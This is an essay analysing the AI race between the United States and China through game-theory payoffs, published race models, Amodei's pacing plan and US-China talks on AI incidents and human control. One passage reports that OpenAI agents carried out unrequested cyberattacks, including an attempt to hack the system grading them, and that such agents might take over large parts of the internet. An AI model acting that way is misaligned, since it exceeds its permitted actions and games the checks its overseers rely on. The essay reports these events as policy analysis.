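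When p1 is 0.15 and D is 50, each country prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In this case, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 27 percent chance that its rival will too. When p1 is 0.05 and D is still 50, each country prefers to do the opposite of its rival, as in a game of chicken.

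The kind of game depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If it adds exactly as much as the first, so that p2 is twice p1, each country faces the same threshold for D whatever its rival does. If it adds less, the countries copy each other over some range of D. If it adds more, each does the opposite of its rival over some range of D. People who say that a limit at home is pointless because the danger will come from abroad anyway are in effect claiming that p2 is barely larger than p1.

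These results depend heavily on what happens to the country that holds back. Suppose that falling behind meant subjugation, with a payoff of −20. With p1 at 0.1, holding back would still be better against a cautious rival if D were above 40, but against a racing rival only if D were above 220. If instead the limit is mild, or the rival's progress depends partly on following the leader, racing alone might get a country 6 and leave the other with 4. The threshold would then fall from 40 to 4. If a government also valued its lead for its own sake, at half the weight it gives its people's welfare, the threshold would rise from 40 to 85.

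The example also assumes that both governments agree about the danger. If p1 is 0.1, and Washington puts the loss from a disaster at 50 while Beijing puts it at 20, Washington holds back and Beijing races. An advocate of restraint would then have to persuade Washington to slow down and convince Beijing that the risk is real.

### What published models add

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and a higher level slows it down. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's safe victory.

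If two teams know that one is ahead, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader chose a higher level, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake. With full enmity, which is 1, and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the leader's safety level to 0.6. A larger lead also raises the leader's safety level, which supports Amodei's view that the United States can be more careful if it is further ahead.

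Knowing who is ahead can make the race more dangerous. In a model where each team's capability can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams that know neither side's capability each choose a safety level of 0.5. If they learn both capabilities, the average safety level falls to about 0.33, because they often discover that they are close and cut corners. More competitors also increase the danger. With five teams that don't know anyone's capability, the safety level falls to 0.2.

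Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that when rivals learn each other's capabilities, they take fewer risks with safety to get ahead if they turn out to be far apart, and more if they turn out to be close. An inspection that shows whether a rival is keeping a promise may also reveal how close the race is, which could make a close race more dangerous.

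Not everyone accepts that a race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust problem, since a race raises the risk of both war and loss of control. A 2026 RAND model includes the returns that countries earn along the way and their beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive.

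Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each state's own interest. In their model a state either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the cost of losing control. A state pauses when its rival pauses if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × Q − 1

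and it pauses even when its rival races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × Q − 1

Here s is the safety of racing (0.85), and Q is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. B is (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The larger σ is, the less racing improves a state's chances. The formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
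|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with a lead of 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower in the same race | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two equal states in a winner-takes-all race would each pause, whatever the other did, if losing control were at least about nine times as bad as winning is good. If it were between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they would be in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause only if the other does too. A ratio of nine is not absurd when losing control means human extinction.

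In the model, when one state leads and C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader has good reason to pause, even though this looks like the outcome that Trump and Johnson warn about. It still wins about 62 percent of the time, and pausing cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent.

The leader can win while pausing only because a pause in this model means continuing more slowly and with perfect safety. The results therefore apply better to careful development than to the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute campaigns for. Two of the seven researchers work at the Institute. In the model, each state also chooses only once and the race ends when one state wins, although in reality the loser could build a dangerous system later.

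Roussel and colleagues argue that states may be getting closer to a moratorium because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polls, expert statements and government action since 2023, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and polls of citizens don't measure how a government weighs the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing to China.

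### Whether dropping the rules brings security

In the models, racing is at least an effective way to win. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must remove safety rules to win the AI race. He says this belief depends on three assumptions: that a faster country gains a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. He rejects all three and concludes that "the only way to win this game is not to play".

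His evidence against a lasting lead is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Percentage gaps are a poor measure of how far behind a country is, and the Chinese lag measured in months has been much steadier. Still, a lead of about half a year that doesn't grow is a modest gain from abandoning rules. A lead like that makes the split of 6 and 4 in the worked example more realistic than 10 and 0.

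On innovation, Abiri reports that companies find well-designed rules helpful, and says that environmental standards gave rise to the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. Tesla did earn a lot by selling emission credits to other carmakers, but BYD also had years of support from the Chinese government. Abiri also cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. That finding fits rules on testing and disclosure, but it doesn't show that a cap on research would do little harm to competitiveness. Europe's limits on genetically modified crops, for example, drove BASF's plant research abroad.

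Security is the most important of the three assumptions. Abiri argues that deregulation makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier now, spreads the ability to make biological weapons in the medium term, and leaves countries with AI they can't control in the long term. He calls for measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. A country that requires its suppliers to screen orders gains some protection no matter which country's AI an attacker used to design a pathogen, though the attacker could still order from a supplier elsewhere.

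Rules on American models offer less protection against a foreign hacker who uses a Chinese one. Bessent has argued that American laboratories need to keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He has a point about defence, because a better model can find security flaws before attackers do. But this supports developing strong models and giving defenders early access to them, which a government can do while keeping safety rules. Abiri's case is therefore strong against the claim that dropping safety rules is enough to make a country secure, but weaker against fears about the effects of a long cap on development.

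A race can also lead to dangers that neither the rules nor the models cover. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that a government might attack its rival's data centres if it believes the rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, or that Beijing might move against Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from. A mistaken belief that the rival is ahead would be enough to prompt such an attack, so the two governments have a reason to talk even if neither intends to slow down.

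### Amodei's three steps

According to The Cairo Review, Amodei warned in 2017 that an American race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". His company, Anthropic, is now one of the leading competitors. In June 2026 it called for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* noted that any market leader would like its competitors to stop trying to catch up, but described Anthropic's leaders as seemingly sincere.

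Amodei's September essay gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, including an attempt to hack the system that graded them. He fears that a similar group could take over large parts of the internet within six to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

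His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way.
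3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On China, he wants any slowdown to come with restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

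By November, Amodei was proposing a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit is the waiting period described earlier. The law would set it at 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic set itself 14 days, which Amodei said the company might lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The wait Anthropic thinks it can adopt alone is therefore roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if all its American competitors had to do the same.

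The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of Amodei's plan but points out that companies have not given evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets. He also thinks the American lead is large enough that China is less of a worry than Amodei suggests, and he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Someone who would still refuse has reasons that don't depend on China.

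### Washington and Beijing

Before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments still agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it. Trump added that the United States would not share its advances because it was far ahead.

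On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He warned against illusions about the two sides' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

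Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control.

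The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", because superintelligence, his name for AI, "may be too super". He gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. On the same trip he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that American officials tightened chip controls just before the summit and that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in December.

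So far the talks have dealt with accidents and the use of weapons, not the speed of research. That is useful, but in the worked example it could encourage a race. If a warning channel cut the loss from a disaster from 50 to 35, with p1 at 0.1, racing would become the better choice for both countries. Each would then expect −3, although each could have had 5 if both had held back. But a channel also gives the two governments practice in keeping small promises, which could make a larger one more believable.

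In September, Chinese commentators were suspicious of Amodei's proposal. Ma Jihua told Qi that American companies had called for a slowdown because Chinese models were improving fast and making it harder for them to stay ahead. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming edge. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said Americans assume that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, spoke more generally, calling for open and inclusive development of AI and saying that fear-mongering and vicious competition served nobody.

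The charge that the proposal is meant to contain China is partly right, because Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead and tighten chip controls. But a plan with that aim can still respond to a real danger. Anthropic has since slowed down a little, which Ma predicted no company would do.

Controls on China make it safer for the United States to slow down alone but could make a joint agreement harder to reach. Suppose that, because of chip controls, mutual restraint gives the United States a payoff of 7 and China a payoff of 3. With p1 at 0.1, China would then gain by breaking the agreement unless it thought it would lose more than 60 in a disaster. Under an equal split, that threshold would be 40. The Cairo Review goes further, arguing that American controls prevent any international system for AI safety. The agreements of September and November show that some cooperation is possible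 despite the controls, though neither has yet required either side to give up anything it wanted.

### Checking compliance and restarting quickly

A country that slows down first loses less if it can quickly find out whether its rival is doing the same. In the prisoner's dilemma in which D is 20, each country gets 5 if both keep an agreement. A country that cheats gets 7, but both get 0 if the other finds out in time and returns to racing. Cheating is therefore worse on average if the chance of timely discovery is above 29 percent. So even imperfect inspections can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each side has a reason to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do so.

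Discovering that a rival has secretly kept going helps a country only if it can then speed up again. Suppose American companies slow to 70 percent of full speed while Chinese companies secretly continue at the old American pace. If the Americans take three months to notice and one month to return to full speed, they lose 1.2 months of their lead. If returning to full speed takes a year, perhaps because Congress has to repeal a law, they lose 4.5 months.

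A government can therefore lose less by going first if it decides in advance when its limit ends. It could set an expiry date, or suspend the limit if its lead over China falls below four months. With a seven-month lead, the second rule would allow ten months of slower research even if China did not slow at all. But published estimates of the lead differ by several months, so the law would have to name a measure, and companies that disliked the limit would have a reason to make the lead look small.

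Companies can also stay ready to speed up by keeping their research teams together and using spare chips for safety work or for customers. The Straits Times reports that during its training delay, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The proposed waiting period is even easier to recover from because it ends by itself.

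Some limits are much easier to check than others. Very large data centres use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so a government could estimate a rival's total computing capacity from outside, but it would have more trouble telling whether the chips were doing research or serving customers. A waiting period is harder to check because the evidence is in how a company uses a model internally. Satellite images would not show this, though an evaluator with employee-like access might see it. Neither the US nor China has announced that it would admit the other's inspectors, and China would probably not accept the word of an American non-profit such as METR without some way of testing it.

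The work on uncertainty about who leads suggests that evaluators in such inspections should report whether a company kept to the limit without revealing how capable its models are, because knowing that a race is close may make rivals cut corners. This would also protect trade secrets, which are one reason companies restrict evaluators' access.

Inspections inside American companies can be useful before China accepts any of its own. If evaluators confirm over several months that those companies are observing a waiting period, officials in Beijing have some evidence that the Americans mean what they say. In a stag hunt, that evidence could lead them to hold back too. If Beijing sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, though, it would take the same evidence as a sign that now is a good time to race, unless it also expected the Americans to find out and speed up again.
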